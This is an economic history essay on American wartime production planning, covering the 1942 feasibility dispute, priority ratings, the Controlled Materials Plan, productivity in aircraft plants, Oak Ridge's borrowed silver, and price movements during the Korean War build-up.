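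Somervell's objection about strategy was partly about who should decide. The committee wanted a supreme war production council, subject to the president, to weigh military, economic and social considerations together. To a general, this meant civilians would help decide how many divisions the Army could have. The economists replied that the services were already making economic decisions, because each one set its requirements without considering what the others would take from the same economy. It takes military judgment to choose which weapons to give up, but not to work out whether the country can produce all of them by a certain date.

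### What overloading does

The economists thought that setting targets too high would reduce the number of finished weapons. In March they warned of new plants without materials, half-finished goods that nobody could complete, and existing factories standing idle.

Suppose each tank needs one hull and one engine, and each part takes one ton of scarce steel. With 200 tons, the country can make 100 tanks. The army orders 150. Hulls are easier to build, so the hull factories start early and use 120 tons. That leaves enough steel for only 80 engines, so the army gets 80 tanks and 40 hulls without engines. If the steel were still split 60–40, the higher target would have to raise the supply to 250 tons just to get back to 100 tanks.

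Somervell and the economists therefore disagreed about whether high targets would bring in more resources than they wasted. The committee conceded that high targets would do some good and no harm if the government controlled production closely enough to keep parts and finished weapons in balance. But the government did not yet have that control. The Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed scarce metals to war programs, did not start until 1943.

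In the summer of 1942, the committee found that factories were well ahead of schedule on some easy items and far behind on many difficult ones. Procurement agencies often ordered much more than manufacturers could make with the available materials, according to HistoryNet, and manufacturers overstated their needs to get a larger share, which made the shortages look worse than they were. The Navy was also months late with its submarine chasers because builders could not get enough of the light diesel engines designed for them. Most of the boats already delivered had heavier engines, which made them too slow. The delay may have been due more to a difficult new engine than to an overloaded economy, but ordering more hulls would not have helped.

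Construction was another source of waste. Fred Searls, the committee's third member, objected to plants that would take steel and labor in 1942 but produce nothing until 1944 or 1945. Such plants make sense in a long war, and building capacity early had worked well in 1940. But by 1942 the government was building new plants with materials that existing factories could have turned into weapons that year.

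### How the dispute ended

The full War Production Board took up the question on October 6, 1942. Somervell admitted that the 1942 program would probably finish about three months late. This came close to conceding the economists' point, because the $8 to $10 billion shortfall they expected was less than three months of output at any plausible rate for early 1943. He still objected to revising the targets, partly because the Army would have to recalculate its whole supply program.

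Kuznets proposed cutting the 1943 program to $75 billion, but the cut could not fall evenly because he treated aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies, about $49 billion in all, as fixed. Reducing the total by about a fifth therefore meant cutting the other programs by nearly half, from $48 billion to $26 billion. Most of that would fall on the ground army, the Navy and construction. He saw that the board could get the same result by scheduling deliveries three months later, which might meet less opposition because nobody would have to formally reduce a target.

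On October 13 the board resolved to tell the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, that the program greatly exceeded the country's capacity. Nelson wrote to them on October 19. He estimated capacity for 1943 at roughly $75 billion, while military requirements were $92 billion, or $97 billion including work left over from 1942. He asked them to choose which deliveries to move into 1944. In late November the Joint Chiefs cut the 1943 program to about $80 billion. The services gave up about $12 billion of their stated requirements for the year, much of which was postponed.

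### How the forecasts fared

The economists badly underestimated how much the economy could grow. Crum and colleagues expected output to rise 10 to 15 percent above its 1941 level. Real gross national product rose 40 percent between 1941 and 1943, according to figures in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, by Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt. Wartime growth is hard to measure because the government bought so many goods with no ordinary market price. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman 1996) puts growth from 1939 to 1944 at 52 percent, while Losman and colleagues' figures imply 93 percent. Scaling down the 1941–43 increase to match Gropman's total would still leave growth of about 24 percent.

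War production did not exceed the forecasts in the same way. Losman and colleagues report that it took 40 percent of output in 1943. If output had grown by either 24 or 40 percent from its 1941 level of $113.5 billion, that share would be roughly $56 to $64 billion at about 1941 prices. This is close to the March estimate of $60 billion, but below the September estimate of $75 to $80 billion and far below the original target of $110 billion. The comparison is rough because the 40 percent share may include some military pay, and because weapons prices changed during the war.

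The March estimate was about right partly because two errors offset each other. The economy grew more than the economists expected, but the war took a smaller share of it than they had assumed. Their figures for 1943 implied that the war would take about half of gross national product, including military pay.

Civilian consumption stayed higher than the economists had assumed. Losman and colleagues find that it rose every year from 1942, adjusted for inflation. Price controls may have hidden a decline in quality, and civilians could not buy new cars or refrigerators, but total consumption was evidently above a bare minimum. Time reported during the war that Nelson said the civilian economy had been cut about as deeply as it would be, while others at his board still disputed whether to stop cutting. The country could probably have produced more weapons with stricter rationing, so the limit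 was partly political. Gropman also thinks output could have been higher, but he blames disputes within government, poor supervision and bad labor relations.

Aircraft output is easier to check because officials counted the planes. In October 1942 a planning committee reported that plants already under construction could build about 107,000 planes in 1943, and perhaps 5,000 more with further new plants. Factories built about 85,000. Nathan's committee had put the attainable number at 105,000 to 110,000, so it had been too optimistic even while arguing for lower targets. But heavy bombers made up a growing share of output, a change that May and Blaisdell had warned a count of planes would miss.

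### How much the economists changed

In *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II*, Edelstein (2001) concludes from the board's documents that Kuznets and Nathan had an immediate effect on war spending in 1942 and 1943. He also argues that the limit they identified, the standard of living Americans would accept, shaped the economy for the rest of the war. The sequence of events supports his conclusion about 1943, since the board adopted the committee's argument and the Joint Chiefs then reduced the program. The case for 1942 is weaker because that year's program fell from $62.6 billion to $55 billion between March and September, before the board's resolution, and the services may have had their own reasons for revising it. But the board had restricted new construction in March, in line with what the committee wanted.

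Lacey goes further, according to the Hoover Institution review, and claims that the economists' work showed the United States could not equip a decisive invasion of Europe in 1943 and so led to its delay until 1944. The review calls the book's subtitle, *How U.S. Economists Won World War II*, hyperbole. The production forecasts weakened the case for an early invasion, but the Allies had other reasons to wait. In July 1942, months before the board's resolution, they had decided to invade North Africa that autumn, which took troops and ships away from any invasion of France. Shipping was a severe limit by itself. Somervell assumed that each soldier sent overseas would need at least ten tons of cargo space, and in May the Planning Committee warned that submarines were sinking ships faster than American yards could replace them.

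Because the forecast changed the program, nobody can know what would have happened if the services had gone ahead with all $97 billion. The cut itself probably did not hold production down, since rough figures for 1943 suggest that production fell short even of the reduced $80 billion program. The forecast would have been self-fulfilling if factories had met the lower target exactly and then stood idle. The cut could still have reduced production if it weakened the effort that high targets were supposed to encourage.

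Aircraft come closest to a fair test of that possibility. Nelson's October letter protected them from the cut, so the cut should have left plane makers more metal and machine tools. They still built about a fifth fewer planes than officials had thought their plants could produce.

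## Bottlenecks, priorities and time to build in the war economy

When the Joint Chiefs cut the 1943 program, they brought total demand closer to what American industry could produce, but somebody still had to decide which factory got the next ton of steel. In an ordinary market, when a mill has more orders than it can fill, the price rises until some buyers give up. In 1942 most of the buyers were military agencies, and money no longer limited their orders. According to *Defensive War*, part of the government's official history of the home front, Congress appropriated almost $100 billion within six months of declaring war and another $60 billion in the next four months, in lump sums that put few limits on what the agencies bought.

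If the steel had gone to the highest bidder, the agencies would have bid against each other with public money, and the one that cared least about cost would have won. The government controlled prices instead, which left the mill with 150 tons of orders and no reason to prefer one buyer to another. Officials first tried ranking the orders, and later rationing the steel.

### Priority ratings and why they inflated

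The rating system began in the summer of 1940. Each rated order had a letter (A, B or C) and a number from 1 to 10. A manufacturer had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order, even if the A-2 order arrived first. A government could rank orders for AI hardware the same way.

Ratings work well as long as few orders carry the highest one. If 60 of the mill's 150 tons of orders are A-1, the mill rolls those first and has 40 tons left for everyone else. But an officer with a lower-rated order can protect it by getting it a better rating. Once all 150 tons are A-1, the mill can no longer use the ratings to decide which 100 tons to roll.

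Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, explain why officials gave out top ratings so freely. An official who gave every contract an A-1 could not be blamed if one was late. Prime contractors could also apply their own rating to orders from their suppliers, for anything they thought they needed. Ratings did not expire, so old orders kept their priority as new ones arrived. In the first half of 1942, agencies placed over $100 billion of contracts, not far short of the country's entire output in 1941. Many manufacturers signed even though their plants were already full. A top rating became only a "hunting license," which let a contractor look for steel but did not guarantee any.

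Officials responded by adding higher ratings. In November 1941 they split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added AA and AAA ratings above them. The Manhattan District, the Army organization that developed the atomic bomb, rose from AA-3 in July 1942 to AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 in July 1944. But other construction projects moved up each time too, according to the District's history of the priorities program (Manhattan District 1947). Early in 1943 the District needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric and found that 80 percent of the company's orders were already rated AA-1.

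The District got its equipment with an AAA rating, which it had special authority to issue. The rating stayed effective because officials rarely used it. From October 1944 to February 1945, all agencies together applied it to about $22 million of orders. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) puts munitions output in this period at more than $5 billion a month.

When two orders had the same rating, the manufacturer had to fill the older one first. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the official history, explains that the Navy might therefore receive electrical equipment for ships it would not launch for another year, while the Army waited for parts it needed at once.

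### The Controlled Materials Plan

Rationing avoids this problem because it assigns quantities. If the War Production Board gives the Army 60 of the mill's 100 tons, only 40 remain for everyone else, and no officer can change that by relabeling an order.

In mid-1942 the board tried to ration materials plant by plant under the Production Requirements Plan. Manufacturers reported their orders, stocks and needs, and the board decided how much of each material they could buy. The reports revealed large excess stocks, but the board had too few staff to run the system. Critics also pointed out that many manufacturers did not know which metals went into which products, and that a plant making a vital part might have to close because someone had lost its form.

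Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who joined the board that September, replaced this system with the simpler Controlled Materials Plan, which drew partly on British practice and rationed only steel, copper and aluminum. Because so many war goods needed at least one of them, the board expected that rationing these metals would also hold down demand for labor and other materials. The board announced the Plan in November 1942, began it on a trial basis in April 1943 and made it compulsory in July. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suspect it took so long because few people with experience controlling materials would move to Washington.

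The Plan passed allotments down the same chain as the contracts:

1. Each "claimant agency," such as the War Department or the Navy, told the board how much of each metal its programs needed. There were seven of these agencies at first and fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).
2. The board compared the requests with expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
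3. An agency that received less than it had requested had to reduce its own programs to fit.
4. The agency divided its allotment among its main contractors. Each share came with a number that served as a ration ticket for a particular program and month.
5. Contractors passed these numbers to their subcontractors along with their orders, until the numbers reached the mills.
6. The mills filled the orders and reported their shipments to the board.

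Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. The board gave allotments directly to some manufacturers that sold standard goods to many buyers, because their metal was hard to trace to one agency.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff see the Plan as a retreat from tighter control, though it is often described as central planning. The board rationed fewer materials than before and stopped deciding how much of them each plant could have, leaving most of those choices to the agencies and their contractors.

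### Requests, allotments and unused metal

The table shows requests and allotments as percentages of expected supply in the last quarter of 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff took the figures from the board's reports.

| Metal | Requested by agencies | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 127 | 109 | 103 |
| Alloy steel | 122 | 108 | 100 |
| Copper | 131 | 105 | 96 |
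| Copper alloys | 120 | 104 | 100 |
| Aluminum | 103 | 93 | 88 |

Agencies asked for 19.599 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5 percent more than the 15.376 million tons the board expected. That gap may overstate the shortage, because the agencies knew the board would cut their requests and so had reason to ask for too much. The office that allocated aluminum parts for aircraft appears to have overstated its needs for two quarters without cutting its production plans when it received less.

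The board allotted more steel than it expected the mills to make, apparently to keep them working at full capacity. But the agencies passed on to their contractors only about 95 percent of their carbon steel allotments that quarter and 93 percent the quarter before. The contractors, in turn, seem to have ordered less than their allotments allowed.

Some agencies may have held metal back for emergencies, which would be consistent with a shortage. But they may also have overstated their needs, changed their programs or found metal elsewhere. The Manhattan District, for example, often redesigned its plants mid-quarter. It needed emergency allotments of some metals and returned surpluses of others. Landon-Lane and Rockoff conclude that the ration tickets cannot have been worth much, and that supply and demand were nearly balanced at official prices.

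Unused allotments could also mean that something else was short. A shipyard that could not get enough valves or motors would have left some of its steel allotment unused. So the unused allotments suggest that metal was no longer the main bottleneck, but other bottlenecks may have remained.

### Did the Plan break the bottlenecks?

Many historians have credited the Plan with the success of American war production. The most influential was Eliot Janeway, who wrote in 1951 that it "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower." His evidence was that munitions output nearly doubled, from just over $30 billion in 1942 to just under $60 billion in 1943. The Army's official history of economic mobilization compared the Plan's launch to D-Day.

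Landon-Lane and Rockoff checked this claim against monthly figures. Munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the Plan became compulsory in July 1943. Output rose only about 16 percent more before peaking, so the Plan cannot explain most of the growth between 1942 and 1943, even if it caused all the growth after July. Simon Kuznets's quarterly estimates, which adjust for the inefficiency of new war industries, show war output rising by only 2.3 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 1943.

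They also tested whether growth sped up when the Plan began. In their main test, they let the average growth rate of a series change once and chose, from all possible months, the one that gave the best fit. They applied this test to total munitions and to categories such as aircraft, ships and guns. Since the charts seemed to show two changes, they tested the early and late parts of the war separately, then used another method that can find several changes at once.

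Nearly every series sped up in January 1942, just after the United States entered the war, and most slowed down in late 1943 or early 1944. Between those dates, only ammunition sped up, in February 1943, two months before the Plan's trial began. Guns and a group of miscellaneous goods slowed down.

The board announced the Plan in November 1942, so manufacturers could have changed their behavior before it started. Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that they did, because the board had little credibility by then and a firm that expected strict rationing would have had a reason to hoard. In a regression that allowed for falling unemployment, they also found that growth in every category except aircraft was slightly faster after the Plan began, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

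The Plan may also have helped factories use their metal and workers more efficiently. In shipyards building for the Maritime Commission, output per hour rose by about 12 percent between July 1943 and its first peak later that year. Landon-Lane and Rockoff treat this as the most the Plan could have added. They think the true effect was much smaller, because long production runs explain most of the gain.

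It is harder to know what would have happened without the Plan. Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that a factory with trained workers and reliable suppliers should be able to maintain its output as long as orders continue. But in the summer and fall of 1942, scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, shut down briefly because materials stopped arriving. The same could have happened in 1943 under the old priority system, although by then the Joint Chiefs had cut the program and many new plants had opened.

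The board had been restricting civilian use of metals since early 1942, so the test also compares one set of government controls with another and cannot show how the economy would have performed without any. Landon-Lane and Rockoff make a strong case that the Plan did not cause the surge in production, but a much weaker case that controls in general made little difference.

### The next bottlenecks

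Priority ratings still governed the supply of components such as valves, motors and bearings when the board introduced the Plan. In February 1943 the board began to approve and freeze delivery schedules for the scarcest components. That June it introduced a second system, which traced components through the chain of contractors to the ships or tanks they were for. It dropped part of this system in February 1944 because the paperwork took too long.

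By 1944, according to the War Production Board, materials and factories were mostly plentiful and component shortages were under control. Labor was the only resource still very scarce. The country had enough workers overall, but particular plants and towns could not find the skills they needed. Similarly, engines and skilled labor came to limit shipbuilding more than steel did.

A purchasing officer who correctly saw that a shortage of steel was delaying his ships in 1942 could therefore still have been wrong to expect more steel to produce many more ships in 1944.

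### Time to build, and factories the government paid for

Landon-Lane and Rockoff offer a simpler explanation: munitions output surged late because factories take time to build. They compare the mobilization to the California gold rush. The government offered good prices, firms and workers rushed in, and weapons appeared in large numbers once the new plants were ready. Corporate profits after taxes rose by about 40 percent between 1939 and 1942.

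The timing fits this explanation. Output sped up in January 1942, a month after Pearl Harbor. Nobody could have built a large factory in a month, so much of the increase probably came from plants started in 1940 and 1941 and from civilian plants switching to war work.

Synthetic rubber is an even clearer case. Japan's advance had cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber, and the government was backing a $600 million program to replace it. *Full Tide of War* gives annual synthetic rubber output.

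| Year | Synthetic rubber produced (long tons) |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 8,383 |
| 1942 | 22,434 |
| 1943 | 231,722 |
| 1944 | 753,111 |

Synthetic rubber output in 1944 was 90 times that of 1941, but in 1942 it was still tiny compared with the 800,000 tons of annual capacity the government was planning. More money in mid-1942 would hardly have raised that year's output, though it might have raised output in 1944. It could also have slowed other programs, because the rubber plants needed some of the same valves as the Navy's escort ships.

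Private firms were unlikely to build all this capacity for orders that would end with the war, so the government took over much of the risk by financing plants itself, often through the Defense Plant Corporation. Critics had accused Alcoa, the main aluminum producer, of expanding too slowly before the war. When the agency offered it profitable, low-risk contracts, Alcoa built new plants, and production tripled between 1941 and 1943. The government thus bought the weapons and often paid for the factories too, which qualifies Landon-Lane and Rockoff's emphasis on the market.

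Public money also led to overbuilding. Agencies signed $12.6 billion of contracts for industrial expansion in the first half of 1942. *Defensive War* reports that many of the resulting factories could not get enough workers or materials, or would have made weapons that the armed forces could not use. The government had financed most of these factories. In April 1942 the War Production Board required its approval for any further expansion, but it automatically approved projects that the armed forces had requested. New projects fell sharply only after the middle of the year.

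### How far aircraft plants could stretch

A plant can also raise output by getting more from the workers and space it already has. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, measured how much American aircraft plants did this during the war, using monthly reports that manufacturers had to send to the Army Air Forces. The reports covered 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, and recorded the hours of direct labor that went into the last plane of each month, the floor space in use and the length of each shift.

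Earlier researchers found that plants became more productive as they built more planes, and many attributed this to learning from experience. But the government also gave more orders to plants that were already productive. Ilzetzki found that the plants that went on to build the most planes had already been more productive than the others.

To separate the two effects, he used changes in military strategy. When the armed forces wanted more bombers, output tended to rise across bomber plants, including those that had not become more efficient. He predicted each plant's output of each model from all other plants' output of the same broad type of aircraft, such as bombers, fighters or trainers. He then compared productivity changes at plants with larger and smaller predicted increases in output.

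A plant that faced 1 percent more demand raised its output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. Total factor productivity, which also counts floor space, rose by a similar amount. So a plant asked for 10 percent more planes would have needed only about 6 or 7 percent more labor after a year.

The gains were larger in plants already working long hours. Ilzetzki divided the plants by how intensively they used their space and equipment early in the war. For the same increase in demand, output per hour rose about 60 percent more in the busier half, and total factor productivity rose about twice as much. He calls this "learning by necessity." A plant that has already added shifts has more to gain from changing how it works than one that still has spare hours to fill. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024), the published version of the study, reports the same pattern.

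Aircraft plants had built planes almost by hand before the war, but during it they adopted assembly lines and interchangeable parts, often with advice from car makers. Ilzetzki and his assistants searched newspapers and company reports for these changes and found them at nearly half the plants. Plants that had built more planes were more likely to adopt new methods a year later, but only if they had been busy early in the war. Ilzetzki calls this evidence suggestive, since the plants may have changed their methods because they expected more orders.

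Plants also sent more work to outside suppliers. In the median plant, the share of labor hours done elsewhere rose from 10 to 30 percent over the war. Busy plants outsourced more when demand increased, but Ilzetzki's estimate of the effect is hard to believe. It implies that a 1 percent increase in demand raised the outside share by 10 percentage points, half of the median plant's increase over the whole war. Outsourcing gave plants access to more workers, but some executives thought supervising suppliers was more trouble than it was worth.

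Managers also tried to reduce absenteeism, which took up about 5 percent of working hours at the median plant at the start of 1943 and 9 percent that December. They introduced child care, buses and prizes for perfect attendance, and by 1945 the rate was back to about 5 percent. When demand rose, absence increased less in plants where people already worked long hours, perhaps because managers there had made more effort to prevent it.

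These results are good evidence that a plant's capacity is not fixed, but they are a limited guide to national output. Ilzetzki measured demand by the planes that plants built, so a plant that received a large order but could not get enough engines would not count as facing high demand. He also compared plants in the same month, so a metal shortage that slowed all of them equally would not affect his estimates.

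Even the busy plants, though under great pressure by peacetime standards, were far from any physical maximum. Ilzetzki compared the hours people worked with the hours they would have worked if plants had run around the clock, all week, with every shift staffed as fully as the Monday morning one. The median plant peaked at 52 percent of that level at the end of 1942, compared with about 35 percent in normal times.

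Aircraft plants may also have been unusual. Alexander Field finds in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* that total factor productivity in manufacturing as a whole fell by 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944, about a tenth in all. Both findings can be true, because an aircraft plant that builds thousands of bombers gets better at it, while a company that switches from tractors to tanks may become less productive for a time. Kuznets estimated that war industries were about 75 percent as efficient in early 1943 as comparable peacetime industries had been in 1939. A government that expects rapid learning to make up for a shortage should also expect to lose some output while firms move into unfamiliar work.

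### Silver in place of copper

Sometimes a program can get around a shortage by using a different material. In 1942 the Manhattan District was planning a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate the type of uranium it needed for a bomb. The plant's huge electromagnets would normally have had copper coils. The District had the president's backing and could issue the highest priority rating, but taking that much copper would have seriously interfered with other war programs, especially artillery shell production.

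Silver conducts electricity better than copper, and the Treasury had a large stock of it. The District first estimated that it needed about 6,000 tons but borrowed about 14,700 as the plant grew. Reed's *Bullion to B-fields* describes how contractors melted the bars between October 1942 and September 1944 and cast the silver into coils and other conductors.

The silver weighed only about 1.4 percent as much as the copper and copper alloys that the War Production Board expected for the last quarter of 1943 alone. But using silver instead of copper let the bomb project go ahead without taking copper from the shell program.

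Few programs could have done the same. The District's own history valued the silver at $250 million, and the Oak Ridge Y-12 Plant's *Our Hidden Past* puts it at $600 million. The project could afford such an expensive metal because it borrowed silver the government already owned, and the magnets did not use it up. After the war the Treasury got back all but 67 tons, which Oak Ridge used until 1970 to separate isotopes for medical research.

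## Rising prices before the goods arrive: the Korean War build-up

When North Korea invaded the South on June 25, 1950, the United States had long since dropped its wartime price controls and metal rationing. For the next seven months, anyone who expected a shortage could bid freely for goods, and consumer prices rose by about 8 percent. The government had barely begun to spend the money Congress was voting for rearmament. When it spent heavily, in 1951 and 1952, consumer prices rose slowly and wholesale prices fell.

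Higher prices are one sign that funding has outrun supply, but here they came before most of the spending.

### General inflation and scarce inputs

Inflation, a rise in the general level of prices, happens when total spending grows faster than the economy can raise output. A military build-up can also make a few scarce inputs expensive while most other prices stay the same. For example, if machine tools account for 1 percent of national spending and their price rises by 30 percent, the general price level rises by only 0.3 percent, but a government equipping tank factories pays 30 percent more for the tools it needs.

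Ramey (2011), in *Identifying Government Spending Shocks*, cites her earlier finding that manufactured goods become significantly more expensive relative to other goods when defense spending surges, as we would expect if weapons industries cannot expand quickly. The price rise of 1950 was much broader, so a shortage of arms-making capacity is unlikely to fully explain it.

### Money, deliveries and prices

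On April 27, 1951, President Truman told his defense officials that they would soon have $34.7 billion for equipment from fiscal 1952 appropriations on top of $27 billion already available, or $61.7 billion in all (Truman Library, 1951). In the fiscal year then ending, the services spent only about $4.3 billion on aircraft and other major equipment.

Truman warned the services not to bid up prices by competing with each other, and complained of procurement officers who tried to buy two years' supplies in two months. If equipment prices had risen by 10 percent before the services signed their contracts, the $61.7 billion would have bought about $5.6 billion less equipment, measured at the old prices.

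The table below compares funding with spending, deliveries and prices. The budget authority comes from Truman's *Annual Budget Message to the Congress* (1952), which gives it only by fiscal year. The spending figures for late 1950 and 1951 are based on the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Annual Economic Review* (1952), which gives the rate at the end of 1951 and the average increase in earlier quarters. The 1952 figure is based on the share of national output that Hickman reports in *Government Expenditures and Government Controls* (1955). The delivery figures come from *Time* and from *Summary Statement No. 2* (1952) by the Office of Defense Mobilization, the agency that directed the build-up.

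| Quarter | Military budget authority for the fiscal year ($ billion) | National security spending, annual rate ($ billion) | Military deliveries per month ($ billion) | Wholesale prices | Consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950, 2nd | | about 18 | | | |
| 1950, 3rd | 50.7 (fiscal 1951) | about 18 | | rising fast | rising |
| 1950, 4th | | about 24 | | nearly flat until December | rising |
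| 1951, 1st | | about 30 | | peak | rising, then nearly flat |
| 1951, 2nd | | about 36 | 1.25 | falling | nearly flat |
| 1951, 3rd | 61.7 (fiscal 1952) | about 42 | 1.7 | falling | nearly flat |
| 1951, 4th | | 45 | | falling | rising slightly |
| 1952, 1st | | about 49 (average for 1952) | 2.4 (March) | falling | rising slightly, then dipping |
| 1952, 2nd to 4th | 52.4 requested (fiscal 1953) | | | lower by year's end | slightly higher by year's end |

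The March 1952 delivery figure includes military construction, which the earlier figures may not. The $61.7 billion of authority for fiscal 1952 matches Truman's equipment figure only by coincidence, since it covers pay and construction as well as weapons, but for only one year.

By the end of 1951, consumer prices were 10.8 percent higher than when South Korea was invaded, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. They had risen only 2.6 percent since the government froze most prices in late January, which implies a rise of about 8 percent before the freeze. Wholesale prices had fallen 2.9 percent since the freeze, while the rate of security spending had grown by roughly half.

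Over fiscal 1951 and 1952 together, the services expected their spending on military personnel to equal about 90 percent of what Congress had granted for it, but their spending on major equipment to equal only about a third. Truman expected the services to put nearly all their spending authority under contract by the end of fiscal 1953, so he did not foresee a lasting problem with placing orders.

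### Buying in fear of shortages

Hickman concluded that private buyers, rather than the government, drove up prices in the first nine months of the war. Another chapter of his study, *The First Nine Months*, reports that retail sales rose 9 percent in July 1950, while personal income rose only 2 percent. In the third quarter, consumers' after-tax income grew by $8.0 billion at an annual rate and their spending by $14.1 billion, so they saved much less. Businesses rushed to buy too, and manufacturers' new orders jumped 16 percent in July.

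People's purchases suggest that they feared shortages. Durable goods such as cars and refrigerators had been the hardest to find during the Second World War, and spending on them rose and fell sharply. Sales at appliance and radio stores rose from 1.5 percent of after-tax income in the spring of 1950 to 2.0 percent in the summer, then fell back to 1.5 percent in the autumn. Spending on services, which nobody can stockpile, rose smoothly with income.

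The buying also rose and fell with the war news. Sales fell in September, when the American landing at Inchon made an early victory seem likely, and surged again after China entered the war and the United Nations forces retreated. Wholesale prices rose sharply in the summer, hardly moved in October and November, then rose sharply again in December and January.

Government spending fits this pattern poorly. After seasonal adjustment, it did not grow in the third quarter of 1950, during the first wave of buying. It began to grow in the fourth quarter, just as the rise in wholesale prices paused.

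Government orders may have mattered more than the spending figures indicate. A contractor buys steel and hires workers long before the government pays for the finished tank, and Hickman notes that the national accounts at first count this work as private inventory investment. Manufacturers' stocks of materials and half-finished goods were growing in late 1950, and some of that growth may have been early work on defense contracts rather than private stockpiling. Bidding by contractors probably added to the price rise, but it cannot explain why households rushed to buy refrigerators.

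In *Two Mobilization Periods*, Hickman treats the build-up before Pearl Harbor, in 1940–41, as about equal in size to that of 1950–51, relative to the economy. Prices rose slowly at first in the earlier build-up and much faster in 1941, as shortages developed, while nearly all of the increase in the later one came in the first nine months.

Unemployment explains only part of the difference. It was 15 percent in the spring of 1940 but only 5 percent in the spring of 1950, so the economy had less room to expand in 1950 and prices were likely to rise sooner. But prices stopped rising in 1951 even though unemployment fell to 3 percent early that year and stayed there. In 1941 prices had risen quickly even though 8 percent of workers were still unemployed at the end of the year. Neither the size of the program nor the number of unemployed workers was enough to predict when prices would rise.

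### When the build-up began

To identify unexpected changes in government spending, economists have a standard method. They predict each quarter's spending from past spending, output and other data, and treat the difference between actual and predicted spending as a surprise. For the Korean War, this method shows a large surprise in the first quarter of 1951.

Ramey argues this is several quarters too late. She read issues of *Business Week* to learn what people expected at the time. In June 1950, before the invasion, the magazine predicted that defense spending would stay at about $15 billion a year. In August it predicted that spending would more than triple by fiscal 1952, and by September it had correctly forecast the rise through fiscal 1954. A manufacturer who read it could therefore start stocking up on materials well before the government's payments grew.

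She identified four build-ups between 1950 and 2001 that began with a sudden change in such forecasts. These dates helped to predict what the standard method counted as surprises, but not the reverse, so the surprises were already partly expected.

Ramey then tested how much the timing mattered. Using her original dates, she found that consumption and real wages fell after news of a build-up. When she moved each date to the first large surprise under the standard method, both appeared to rise. For Korea, the date moved by only two quarters, from the third quarter of 1950 to the first quarter of 1951.

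Ben Zeev and Pappa (2017), in *Chronicle of a War Foretold*, instead identified news by searching for changes that best explained defense spending over the next five years but were unrelated to current spending. Their results correlate strongly with Ramey's, which makes it less likely that hers depend on how she read the magazine.

Wholesale prices rose after the news of the build-up, peaked in early 1951 and then fell. An economist who made the same mistake and dated the build-up to early 1951 would find that prices fell once it began, and might conclude that rearmament had lowered them.

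Still, Ramey's work does not show that expected military spending caused the inflation. News of the build-up coincided with fear of another world war, and Hickman thought the program would have had very different effects without the fighting. Ramey's consumption measure in these tests also leaves out durable goods, which people were rushing to buy in 1950. Announcing a large program in peacetime might not alarm households at all, but firms that needed the same scarce inputs would still have a reason to buy early.

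### The Defense Production Act and the price freeze

Truman did not ask for general price controls at first. According to *Drastic Measures*, a history of American wage and price controls, his economic adviser Leon Keyserling argued that controls would interfere with expanding production, which he saw as the only real hope of avoiding inflation. The landing at Inchon then raised hopes of a short war and delayed controls further.

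Congress did give the president the power to impose them. The Defense Production Act became law on September 8, 1950, and revived much of the legal machinery of the Second World War. Vawter (1983), in *Industrial Mobilization*, lists the purposes of its seven parts:

1. to rank orders and allocate materials
2. to requisition property
3. to expand productive capacity and the supply of raw materials
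4. to control wages and prices
5. to settle labor disputes
6. to restrict consumer and real estate credit
7. to bring small businesses into the program

The act therefore let the government limit private demand while helping industry expand. Officials could lend money for new plants, guarantee bank loans and promise to buy a mine's output at a set price. A separate tax law let firms write off the cost of approved plants over five years, much faster than usual.

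The government wanted this capacity for more than the war in Korea. In April 1950, two months before the invasion, NSC-68, a report to the National Security Council, had warned that the Soviet Union might be able to launch a decisive atomic attack by 1954. Officials planned to raise steel capacity from 100 million to 120 million tons a year by 1954 and to double aluminum capacity.

The act may also have encouraged the buying it was supposed to restrain. Congress debated it in July and August 1950, and Hickman lists talk of rationing as one reason people expected shortages. He also suspects that some sellers raised prices in December and January to get ahead of a freeze.

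Retail sales began to fall immediately after the freeze on January 26, 1951, but Hickman's *The Deflationary Phase* cites a consumer survey that casts doubt on whether the freeze was the cause. About seven in ten households still expected prices to rise during the year, and people interviewed after the freeze gave much the same answers as those interviewed before it.

Wholesale prices are another reason for doubt. An index of 28 commodities with especially sensitive prices fell by 15.7 percent after the freeze. A ceiling can stop a price from rising, but it cannot by itself push the price below the ceiling. Officials did order some price cuts, but by 1952 they were also preparing to suspend ceilings on goods selling well below the legal limit. Demand for these goods had evidently weakened, or supply had improved.

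Hickman thinks the most important reason for the change was that people could see the shops were full. Retail stocks rose by 11 percent between January and May 1951, while sales fell by 7 percent. In July, Time's *Mobilization* found stores still offering aluminum ski poles and metal-hulled cabin cruisers. A family that had bought a refrigerator in January to avoid a shortage did not need another in June, and by then it had little reason to fear a shortage.

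The freeze may still have helped. Hickman suggests that people expected controls to slow inflation even if they did not stop it, which would have made waiting to buy less costly. The survey did not measure how much people expected prices to rise, so we cannot use it to test this idea.

### Credit and taxes

Limits on credit did not prevent the second wave of buying. The government tightened mortgage terms in July 1950 and restricted consumer credit in September and October. Sales fell that autumn, but so did sales of nondurable goods, which people rarely bought on credit, so the limits may not explain the whole decline. Bank loans grew by $7.5 billion in the second half of the year, and shoppers returned that winter.

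A larger change came in March 1951, when the Federal Reserve reached an agreement with the Treasury and cut back the government bond purchases that had been adding to banks' reserves. Bank lending slowed, and according to the Council of Economic Advisers, loans grew more than twice as much in the nine months before the end of March as in the nine months after. But retail sales had already started falling in February, so the agreement more likely prolonged the calm than started it.

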